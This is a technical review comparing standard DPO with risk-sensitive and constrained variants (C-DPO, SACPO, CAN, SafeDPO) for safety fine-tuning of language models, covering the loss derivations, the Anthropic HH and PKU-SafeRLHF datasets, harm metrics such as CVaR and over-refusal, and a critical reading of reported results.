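# Risk-sensitive preference optimization compared with standard DPO on safety data: the experimental results

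## Direct preference optimization, the safety datasets and the scores

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a large language model on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure in which the developer first trains a separate model to score answers. Developers use DPO to make models more useful and to reduce harmful answers.

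Standard DPO treats both aims the same way and does not distinguish a slightly worse answer from a dangerous one. Since 2024, several research groups have published variants that try to address this. Some limit harm or rule out unsafe answers, some give extra weight to bad outcomes, and some guard against wrong labels. "Risk-sensitive" is a loose name for all of these variants. The groups generally report less harmful output than with standard DPO. The strength of that evidence depends on which labels the standard version was trained on, which score the researchers chose and who did the scoring.

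### From preference pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two answers to it, the preferred one y_w and the rejected one y_l. In RLHF, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the developer uses such pairs to train a reward model, which assigns each answer a number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices people make:

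$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance.

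The developer then trains the language model, written π_θ, to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually already learned to follow instructions from example answers. The KL divergence D_KL measures drift, which is how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The setting β determines how strongly the objective penalizes drift.

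DPO rests on the fact that this maximization has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

Nobody can compute the rescaling factor Z(x), because it is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the awkward second term is the same for both and drops out of the difference. What remains depends only on each answer's log-ratio, which compares its probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model:

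$$v_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting the two log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[v_\theta(x,y_w) - v_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training needs only the preference pairs and the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model assign to the answers in them.

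At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The effect is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, and it weakens as the gap between the two answers widens. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can also fall when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. This is a drawback for safety training, because making a harmful answer less likely does not determine what the model will write instead.

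A low β lets the model move far from the reference model during training, while a high β keeps it close. For example, for the model to imply a 73% preference for y_w, the value inside σ must be 1, so the two log-ratios must differ by 10 when β = 0.1 but only by 2 when β = 0.5. Two DPO runs on the same data can therefore behave quite differently if they use different β, so a win over DPO at one arbitrary setting is weaker evidence than a win over a DPO baseline tuned as carefully as the new method.

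### What the variants change

Most of the safety variants start from a cost c(x, y), a harm score that is above zero when an answer is unsafe. One group of methods adds a condition to the RLHF objective, namely that the *average* cost over all answers stay below a chosen limit. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats that condition as a relaxation that earlier work adopted because it is easy to compute with, and returns to the stricter requirement that every answer have a cost of zero or less, so that the ideal model gives unsafe answers no probability. Methods with a risk measure replace an average somewhere in the calculation with a quantity that gives more weight to bad outcomes. For example, *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but subtracts a term inside σ that compares the two answers, token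 by token (a token is a word or part of a word), by how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. "Risk" in the title refers to this drift, not to how harmful the text is. Robust variants keep the same definition of harm but assume that some labels are wrong, or that the preferences in use will differ from those in the data, and they alter the loss to reduce the effect of such errors.

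### Anthropic HH

HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected the data. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's language models and picked one of two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others did red teaming, in which they deliberately tried to provoke the models into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* reply. For safety training, the reply they passed over has to count as the preferred one.

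The collection came in three batches:

| Batch | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-many sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models updated weekly | 22,000 | none |

The dataset has more than two and a half times as many helpfulness comparisons as red-teaming ones. Later papers usually treat it as a single set of about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies with one preference label, and Zhang and colleagues describe it this way too.

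One label per pair is of limited use for safety work because it identifies the better reply but not whether that reply is acceptable. Both replies in a red-teaming pair may be harmful, or both may be fine, so anyone who wants to apply a limit on harm to this dataset needs a separate cost model. The label also omits the strength of the preference. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference and treated the rest as equal.

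The labels are also noisy. Anthropic let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter workers by the quality of their choices. When the company's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unlucky, and some of the disagreement must reflect taste rather than error, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the labels are bad. Agreement is still low enough to make robustness to bad labels a practical concern on this dataset.

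Under the red-teaming instructions, the worker picks the more harmful reply and the conversation continues from it, so these dialogues move steadily in a harmful direction. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but conceded that it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

### PKU-SafeRLHF

The second dataset, from Peking University, includes much more information about each pair of answers. Most work on safety constraints uses a version called PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries, according to Kim and colleagues. Each entry contains a prompt and two answers, with one label for the more helpful answer and a separate label for the safer one. Each answer is also labeled safe or unsafe.

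*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, larger release of 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. The release sorts unsafe answers into nineteen harm categories. Six concern crime: drugs, cybercrime, white-collar crime, economic crime, human trafficking and copyright. Eight concern injury to people: violence, physical harm, psychological harm, mental manipulation, insults, discrimination, sexual content and violations of privacy. The other five cover public health, public order, national security, damage to the environment and cruelty to animals. An answer can belong to several categories, and some categories overlap heavily. For example, the correlation between economic and white-collar crime is 0.55.

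Each unsafe answer also receives one of three severity levels:

| Level | Impact | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small, local effect, within the law | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly a death, and possibly a breach of the law | A government or professional agency |
| Severe | Harm to whole groups: mass casualties, or great economic or environmental damage | National or international resources |

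Not every combination exists. The annotation guide has no severe level for copyright and no minor level for human trafficking.

Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in this release, following instructions to produce questions that break a safety guideline. The answers come from Alpaca models, which are versions of Meta's Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A team of 28 annotators labelled them with help from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Agreement is much higher than on Anthropic HH. Crowdworkers matched the researchers on 83.8% of labels, and GPT-4 matched the researchers on 86.2%. These figures deserve some caution because the annotators saw GPT-4's recommended label before choosing their own. The same caution applies when an experimenter trains on these labels and then uses GPT-4 to grade the outcome, because GPT-4 helped produce the labels.

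### Why "standard DPO" can mean two different things

Each pair in the PKU data has two preference labels, so a researcher who wants to run standard DPO must choose one. Two examples from Ji and colleagues show how much this choice matters.

In one example, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how to route the money through an intermediary, and the annotators marked it unsafe, with moderate severity. The other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. This second answer was rated both more helpful and more harmless, so DPO would train the model to prefer it whichever label was used.

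The other example is a request for the best way to break into a government database. Both answers describe phishing attacks, and the annotators marked both as unsafe and severe. They judged the first answer more helpful and the second less harmful. With the same prompt, answers and loss, DPO on the helpfulness label makes the first answer more likely relative to the second, and DPO on the harmlessness label does the reverse.

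Such conflicts follow from the annotation rules. Annotators rate helpfulness by accuracy, the amount of relevant information and how well the answer does what the user asked. An answer to a question about making a bomb becomes more dangerous as it improves on all three.

Kim and colleagues therefore use two baselines, which they name DPO-HELPFUL and DPO-HARMLESS. Beating DPO-HELPFUL on harm is a low bar for a safety method, because that model's labels ignore safety and in some pairs taught it to favour the fuller set of instructions for a crime. A win over DPO-HARMLESS is much stronger evidence, because that model was trained on safety comparisons. But its labels only rank the two answers, so in the database example it learns to prefer one set of instructions for an intrusion over another. Only the safe/unsafe marks show that neither answer is acceptable, and neither baseline uses them. When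 a new method that uses the marks does better, part of the gain may come from the extra labels rather than the new loss.

"DPO trained on Anthropic HH" can describe very different models. A model trained on the whole dataset learns from a mixture that is mostly about helpfulness, while one trained only on the red-teaming part learns something close to the opposite. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting the other.

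### Three ways to score harm

Experimenters compare two trained models by having them answer the same test prompts and scoring the answers. On the PKU data, the usual scorer is a cost model, a language model trained to output a single number for how harmful an answer is. A score of zero is meant to mark the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Zero has no such meaning for an ordinary reward model, which learns only from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them would change nothing. Ji and colleagues also train their cost model on the safe/unsafe labels, with a penalty whenever a harmful answer scores below zero or a harmless one above it. When human raters graded answers for safety, the model's zero fell close to their boundary between safe and unsafe.

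From costs c₁, …, c_n on n answers, researchers compute two common summaries:

$$\text{harmless ratio} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } c_i \le 0}{n}, \qquad \text{mean harmlessness} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The harmless ratio depends only on the sign of each cost. Mean harmlessness also depends on the size of each cost, but very safe answers can cancel out a dangerous one.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, looks only at the bad end of the distribution. For a random cost C and a level α between 0 and 1 it is

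$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\right\}$$

where (C − η)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold η, or zero if it does not. The minimum falls at the threshold that cuts off the worst 1 − α share of cases, and the value of the whole expression is the average cost within that share. So α = 0.9 gives the average over the worst tenth of answers, and α = 0.75 the average over the worst quarter. Zhang and colleagues place measures of this type between two older approaches: the risk-neutral one, which considers only the average, and the worst-case one, which plans for the greatest possible cost. Moving α from 0 towards 1 takes CVaR from the first to the second.

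An invented example shows how the summaries can conflict. Model A gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15. Model B gives ten answers, all with a cost of −2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −3 | −2 |
| Mean harmlessness | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless ratio | 90% | 100% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | +3 | −2 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | +15 | −2 |

A has the better mean, because nine very safe answers outweigh one that is badly unsafe. B is better on the harmless ratio and in the tail. For the worst tenth of A, any threshold η between −5 and 15 gives a result of 15. With η = −5, for example, one answer in ten exceeds the threshold by 20, so the average excess is 2 and the formula gives −5 + 10 × 2 = 15. The worst quarter of A is two and a half answers, the one at +15 and one and a half at −5, which average +3. B is better for every tail smaller than two thirds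 of the answers. Beyond that point A is better, because the tail includes enough of its safe answers to outweigh the unsafe one.

The example matters for choosing between training methods. If the limit on average cost were −2.5, model A would pass and model B would fail, although B never gave an unsafe answer. The harmless ratio doesn't measure how harmful an unsafe answer is. If A's one bad answer had a cost of +1 instead of +15, the ratio would still be 90%, but the worst-tenth figure would drop from 15 to 1. A paper that reports only a mean or only a harmless ratio therefore reveals little about tail harm, the harm in the worst small share of answers.

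CVaR has weaknesses too. Chance affects it more than the mean because it uses fewer answers. With one answer for each of the 3,000 test prompts in the 30K version, the worst tenth is 300 answers and the worst hundredth is only 30. CVaR also depends on the cost model's scale far from zero. Ji and colleagues found that their costs track human safety grades reasonably well, but they trained the model on comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, without the severity levels, so a cost of 15 need not mean three times as much harm as a cost of 5. Researchers also apply CVaR to different things, such as the worst quarter of answers by harm or the worst few percent of next-token choices by drift, and an improvement in one of these tails implies nothing about the other.

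### Judges and over-refusal

The cost model is one of three kinds of judge in this literature. It is cheap to run and always gives the same answer the same score, but if its training labels come from the same dataset as those of the model it grades, the two share any errors in those labels. A general language model such as GPT-4 can also grade answers from written instructions. Kim and colleagues have GPT-4 score harmlessness from 0 to 10 and count anything above five as harmless, so their harmless ratio from GPT-4 uses a different cut-off from the one based on the cost model. Human raters come closest to what these studies are trying to measure, but they are slow and expensive, so studies use few of them. Kim and colleagues had five people rate answers to 100 test questions. The three kinds of judge do not always rank the same models in the same order.

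A model that refuses every request would get a perfect harmless ratio from all of them, so the ratio is hard to interpret without a separate check for over-refusal. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts use alarming words in an innocent setting, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. Kim and colleagues define the over-refusal rate as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses in full or in part.

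## C-DPO, SACPO and CAN: limits on average harm

Constrained DPO (C-DPO), Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO) and Constrained Alignment via Dualization (CAN) all appeared in the spring of 2024 and address the same problem. The developer keeps the RLHF objective but requires the expected cost, meaning the average over prompts and answers, to stay at or below a limit C:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le C$$

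An earlier method, Safe RLHF, solves this with reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of computing power and is often unstable. The 2024 methods use DPO instead, keeping its loss but changing the labels, the reference model or β.

### How a limit becomes a price

All three methods replace the limit with a combined reward:

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ sets how many points of reward a response loses for each point of cost, the measure of harm. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and full instructions have a reward of 6 and a cost of 10, while a refusal has a reward of −2 and a cost of −8. At λ = 0.4, the instructions score 6 − 4 = 2 and the refusal scores −2 + 3.2 = 1.2, so training favours the instructions. At λ = 1, the instructions score −4 and the refusal scores 6, so training favours the refusal.

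As long as some model stays strictly below the limit, as one that always refuses usually would, there is a value of λ at which the best model for the combined reward is also the best model under the limit. If λ is too low, the model exceeds the limit, and if it is too high, the model loses more helpfulness than the limit requires. The methods differ mainly in how they search for the right value.

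Even at the right value, the limit applies only to the average. Suppose every safe answer has a cost of −a, every unsafe answer has a cost of +b, and a share p of answers is unsafe. The average cost is pb − (1 − p)a, so a limit of zero permits

$$p \le \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With a = 2 and b = 38, the limit allows five severely harmful answers in every hundred, because the other 95 contribute −190 and cancel the +190 from the five. If the safe answers become safer, with a cost of −10 each, the permitted share of equally severe answers rises to 21%, although the added safety doesn't help users who receive the harmful ones.

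The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r_λ/β). This factor is never zero, so at every finite λ the ideal model can still give any harmful answer that the reference model could give.

### C-DPO: train, measure, adjust

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, look for λ by repeated training. C-DPO needs a reward model and a cost model from the start, and it scores every answer in the training set once with both. It then repeats a cycle:

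1. In each pair, label the answer with the higher r − λc as the preferred one.
2. Run DPO on the new labels.
3. Sample 1,000 training prompts, generate four answers to each and compute their average cost.
4. Raise λ if the average is above the limit, and lower it if the average is below.

C-DPO changes λ by 0.04 times the distance between the average cost and the limit, so an average cost of 5 with a limit of zero raises λ by 0.2. At the end, C-DPO returns the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit. In the experiment, λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4 after eight or nine rounds.

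Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset from the Peking University group with the same kinds of labels as PKU-SafeRLHF, and then used 15,000 BeaverTails pairs for DPO and C-DPO. For the test, they drew 2,000 prompts, generated five answers to each and scored them with the same reward and cost models that had supplied the training labels. The DPO baseline used β = 0.1 and labels from the reward model alone, so it was a helpfulness baseline. The experiment had no DPO model trained on safety labels.

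| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Spread of cost (±) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Compared with DPO, C-DPO lowers average cost by 13 to 22 points and reward by 2 to 3 points. The cost reduction is large, but the DPO baseline was trained for helpfulness, which makes it easy to beat on cost. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is also inexact, because that model started from Alpaca-7B.

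Liu and colleagues call the version with λ = 0.4 optimal because it has the highest reward among the models that meet the limit of zero. They acknowledge that it gives more harmful answers than the version with λ = 1, and that their objective puts little emphasis on variance. They report neither a harmless ratio nor CVaR, although their review of related work lists CVaR constraints as a known option in reinforcement learning.

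The spreads allow a rough estimate of both. If they are standard deviations and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of the answers at λ = 0.4 are unsafe, and the worst tenth has an average cost of about 29. The corresponding figures are 22% and 12 at λ = 1, and 75% and 45 for the DPO baseline. Real costs may not follow a bell curve, so these numbers are only indications. They suggest that C-DPO reduced tail harm compared with helpfulness-trained DPO, but also that a model can satisfy the limit while answering unsafely almost half the time. In one published sample consistent with this, the model with λ = 0.4 gave directions for smuggling goods across a border, while the one with λ = 1 described how to import goods legally.

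### SACPO: helpfulness first, then safety

C-DPO trains a new model for every λ it tries and depends on two scoring models throughout. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid the scoring models by splitting the ideal model into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)}_{\text{result of helpfulness training}} \cdot \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\, c(x,y)\Big)$$

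The first factor is the model that DPO on helpfulness labels would ideally produce. The second has the same form as a second round of DPO, on safety labels, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β, so SACPO runs DPO twice. A smaller β/λ penalizes harm more and allows larger departures from the helpful model.

The two rounds can use different datasets or algorithms. In theory they can come in either order, because multiplication does not depend on order. In the experiments, reversing the order usually gave comparable models, but at β/λ = 0.01 there was a noticeable gap that Wachi and colleagues could not fully explain. RSA, a later method with a token-level risk measure, builds on the same two-step scheme.

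SACPO has no procedure for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues argue that measurements of a language model's safety are too noisy to adjust λ by during training, so they try several values and compare the results. P-SACPO, a variant that needs less compute, trains only the helpful model and one very cautious model, then averages their weights. Changing the proportions in the average gives intermediate models without further training. P-SACPO worked better than averaging two models trained separately on helpfulness and safety.

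Wachi and colleagues started with a reproduced version of Alpaca-7B and trained it on more than 30,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the starting model's, with 129 ordinary prompts to test helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts to test harmlessness. β was 0.1 in the first round, so the four SACPO rows correspond to λ = 10, 4, 2 and 1.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
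|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, β = 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO, safety labels, β = 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |

The SACPO experiment has better baselines than the C-DPO experiment because they include DPO on safety labels. SACPO has no advantage over that DPO model in harmlessness, since its best result is 80.5% and the DPO model's is 81.1%. SACPO may improve helpfulness, where the same SACPO model leads by 8 points.

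Wachi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade every answer three times and found standard deviations of about one point or less. These deviations measure the judge's inconsistency but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. That standard error is about 4 points, both for a win rate near 80% on 83 prompts and for one near 65% on 129 prompts. The difference in harmlessness is therefore negligible, and the 8-point lead in helpfulness is suggestive but not conclusive. The table also reports four settings for SACPO but only one for each DPO baseline. A safety-trained DPO model with a higher β might also have traded some harmlessness for helpfulness.

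Using separate prompts to measure helpfulness and harmlessness is sensible because, in early tests on red-teaming prompts, GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than Wachi and colleagues thought they were. The team therefore measured helpfulness on harmless requests. The separation is incomplete, however, because under GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness, an already safe answer should also try to be informative. Kim and colleagues later tested for over-refusal and found that SACPO refused 2.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

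When Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) replaced DPO, it worked well in the helpfulness round but did much worse than DPO in the safety round. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it does not need pairs. Wachi and colleagues also applied SACPO to Anthropic HH, with Llama 2 and Pythia as base models, and report that it performed well.

A win rate measures how often a model's answers beat another's, but not by how much. A model could win 80% of the comparisons and give disastrous answers in the other 20%, so these results don't measure tail harm.

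### CAN: λ computed before training

CAN goes back to calculating λ but needs only one set of sampled answers to do it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, write the limit as a required improvement: the trained model's average safety score g, which is the cost with its sign reversed, must exceed the reference model's by at least b. They then show that the right λ minimizes

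$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\, h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right], \qquad h = g - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] - b$$

Every answer in this formula comes from the reference model, which exists before training begins. The function is convex, so any minimum a search finds is the lowest one. The developer can therefore sample answers once, score them and find λ on an ordinary computer, then train a single model.

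An invented example shows why this works. For some prompt, the reference model gives two answers equally often. One is helpful but harmful, with r = 2 and g = −3, and the other is a refusal, with r = 0 and g = 3, so the model's average safety is zero. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the combined scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so the ideal trained model gives the harmful answer 27% of the time and has an average safety of about 1.4. Raising λ to 1 changes the scores to −1 and 3, which reduces the harmful answer's share to 2% and raises average safety to 2.9. A developer who needs an improvement of about 1.4 can therefore choose λ = 0.5 before training any model.

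C-DPO estimates the same quantity by training a model at each step, which takes far more computation. Huang and colleagues also point out that its update does not keep λ from falling below zero. A negative λ would reward harm, though this did not happen in the C-DPO experiment.

CAN comes in two versions. The model-based version, MoCAN, takes r and g from existing reward and cost models. It computes λ, then relabels the training pairs at random, with the answer that has the higher r + λg more likely to be labeled as preferred, and runs DPO on the relabeled pairs. The preference-based version, PeCAN, replaces the reward and cost models with two DPO models, one trained on helpfulness labels and the other on safety labels. It uses the changes in their log-probabilities as scores to compute λ and relabel the pairs for a third DPO run.

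Huang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. To compute λ, they used 1,000 prompts with 128 sampled answers each. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt the estimate was too high, especially for demanding safety targets. They chose eight targets for b, from −1.4 to 5.4, and compared the predicted safety improvement with that of the trained models on the test prompts. The predictions were close, and the models nearly met their targets. This is good evidence that the calculation works when safety is measured by the cost model that also supplied g and the training labels, but the test could not reveal harm that this cost model misses.

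GPT-4 Turbo compared each method's answers with those of the starting model, on prompts from the same two sources as the SACPO experiment. The baselines were DPO trained only on helpfulness labels, DPO trained only on safety labels, and Safe RLHF. Huang and colleagues plot helpfulness against safety, and on these curves MoCAN had the highest safety win rate at any given level of helpfulness. PeCAN did slightly worse, which they attribute to inaccurate scores from its two preliminary models. They also plot the full distribution of safety scores before and after MoCAN training, and it visibly shifts towards safety, but they do not calculate CVaR or any other average over the worst answers.

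### The rerun of MoCAN and PeCAN

Kim and colleagues, who developed the competing method SafeDPO, later retrained both versions using the official CAN code without changes, the same base model and dataset, and λ values from the original trade-off curves. They replaced the original judges with a newer pair of scoring models from the Peking University group, the unified reward and cost models. They scaled helpfulness so that their own fine-tuned starting model scores 0 and DPO-HELPFUL scores 10.

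| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.38% | −0.38 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.88% | 3.94 |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.63% | 4.33 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.50% | −1.64 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.13% | −1.59 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.13% | −0.91 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.75% | −0.24 |

PeCAN becomes safer but less helpful as λ rises. At λ = 0.15, it is fairly helpful, but about half of its answers are unsafe. At 3.2, nine in ten answers are safe, but it has lost almost all of its gain in helpfulness. Most of that change happens between 0.15 and 1.0, and Kim and colleagues tested no values in between. A single row of the results could therefore make PeCAN look either safe or unsafe.

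A twentyfold increase in λ raises MoCAN's harmless ratio by only 9 points. Under the same judges, DPO-HELPFUL had a harmless ratio of 38.6%, and DPO-HARMLESS had 76.8% with a helpfulness of 1.04. By these numbers, MoCAN is barely safer than a model trained without regard to safety, which is hard to reconcile with the original claim that it offered the best safety at every level of helpfulness.

Comparing the two versions at similar levels of safety removes part of the conflict. MoCAN at λ = 2.0 and PeCAN at λ = 0.15 are both safe about half the time, and MoCAN is slightly more helpful, as Huang and colleagues found. The versions differ in how far they moved along the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Their λ values are not comparable, because λ multiplies a cost model's score in MoCAN and a difference in log-probabilities in PeCAN. A λ of 2.0 may be only a weak penalty on harm in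 MoCAN.

The change of judge probably accounts for some of the remaining difference, because training on one cost model's scores may produce gains that are smaller when a second cost model scores the answers. The change of measure could also contribute. A safety win rate measures improvement over the starting model, so a model that turns very harmful answers into moderately harmful ones can win most comparisons and still have a low harmless ratio. The rerun changed both the judge and the measure, so it cannot separate their effects.

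Using the official code unchanged is a fair way to check a published result, but it does not produce a tuned baseline. The table in Kim and colleagues stops at λ = 2.0, although a developer who wanted a safe model from MoCAN would have raised λ further after seeing a harmless ratio below 50%. The table also uses fixed values of λ, so it leaves out CAN's distinguishing step of computing the λ that a given safety target requires. The low MoCAN figures are sound evidence about the four settings tested, but they only weakly indicate the best that the method can do.

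## SafeDPO: relabelled pairs and a safety margin

C-DPO, SACPO and CAN limit only the average cost, so even an ideal model trained with them can give some unsafe answers. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, starts from the stricter requirement that no answer have a cost above zero. It uses no reward model, cost model or search for λ. The developer edits the preference pairs according to their safe/unsafe labels, then runs DPO once with one extra term in the loss. Training took 23 minutes on 16 A100 GPUs, compared with more than nine hours for Safe RLHF.

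### Keep, swap or drop

SafeDPO starts from the helpfulness labels. The next step depends on the safe/unsafe marks:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, so the safe answer becomes the preferred one.
- If both answers are unsafe, the developer drops the pair.

A conference slide by Kim and colleagues uses the example of a user who feels upset and might do something bad. The three pairs in the table below are based on this example, but their rankings and the last unsafe answer are invented.

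| More helpful answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't support harm, but I can help you cope" (safe) | "I can't help with that" (safe) | Keep: prefer the offer of help |
| "Act on it to feel better" (unsafe) | "I can't help with that" (safe) | Swap: prefer the refusal |
| Advice on how to do it unnoticed (unsafe) | "Act on it to feel better" (unsafe) | Drop: learn nothing |

Standard DPO on helpfulness labels would train the model to prefer the unsafe answer in the last two pairs. SafeDPO reverses the preference in one of these pairs and drops the other pair. It would also drop the earlier database example, in which both answers describe phishing attacks.

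The relabelling rule uses only the safe/unsafe labels, so it treats a mildly harmful answer and a disastrous one the same. SafeDPO is therefore designed to make harm less frequent, but it has no mechanism for making the remaining harm less severe. It also drops the pairs in which both answers are unsafe, from which a model could learn which answer is worse.

### Why the ideal model never gives an unsafe answer

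The theory replaces the ordinary reward with one that is infinitely bad for unsafe answers:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ -\infty & \text{if } c(x,y) > 0 \end{cases}$$

As in ordinary DPO, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r_c/β), then rescaled. This factor is zero for an unsafe answer, so the answer's probability is also zero.

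Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe answer 60% of the time, a bare refusal 30% of the time and a supportive reply 10% of the time. Their ordinary rewards are 3, 0 and 2, and β is 1. Without a safety requirement, the ideal model would give the unsafe answer 92% of the time. With r_c, it would never give that answer. The ordinary rewards would still affect how often it gives the other two, with the refusal at 29% and the supportive reply at 71%.

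The argument assumes that the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability δ on every prompt, because otherwise there would be little or no probability on safe answers to rescale. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since a model can always refuse.

The reward r_c also explains the editing rule. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a safe answer beats an unsafe one with probability 1 because the difference between their rewards is infinite, so SafeDPO swaps any pair in which the unsafe answer won. Between two safe answers, r_c equals the ordinary reward, so their order stays the same. Between two unsafe answers, the formula is undefined because it would subtract infinity from infinity, and SafeDPO can drop the pair because the ideal model never writes either answer. DPO on the edited pairs then has the same loss as DPO on preferences generated by r_c, without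 needing to know r or c.

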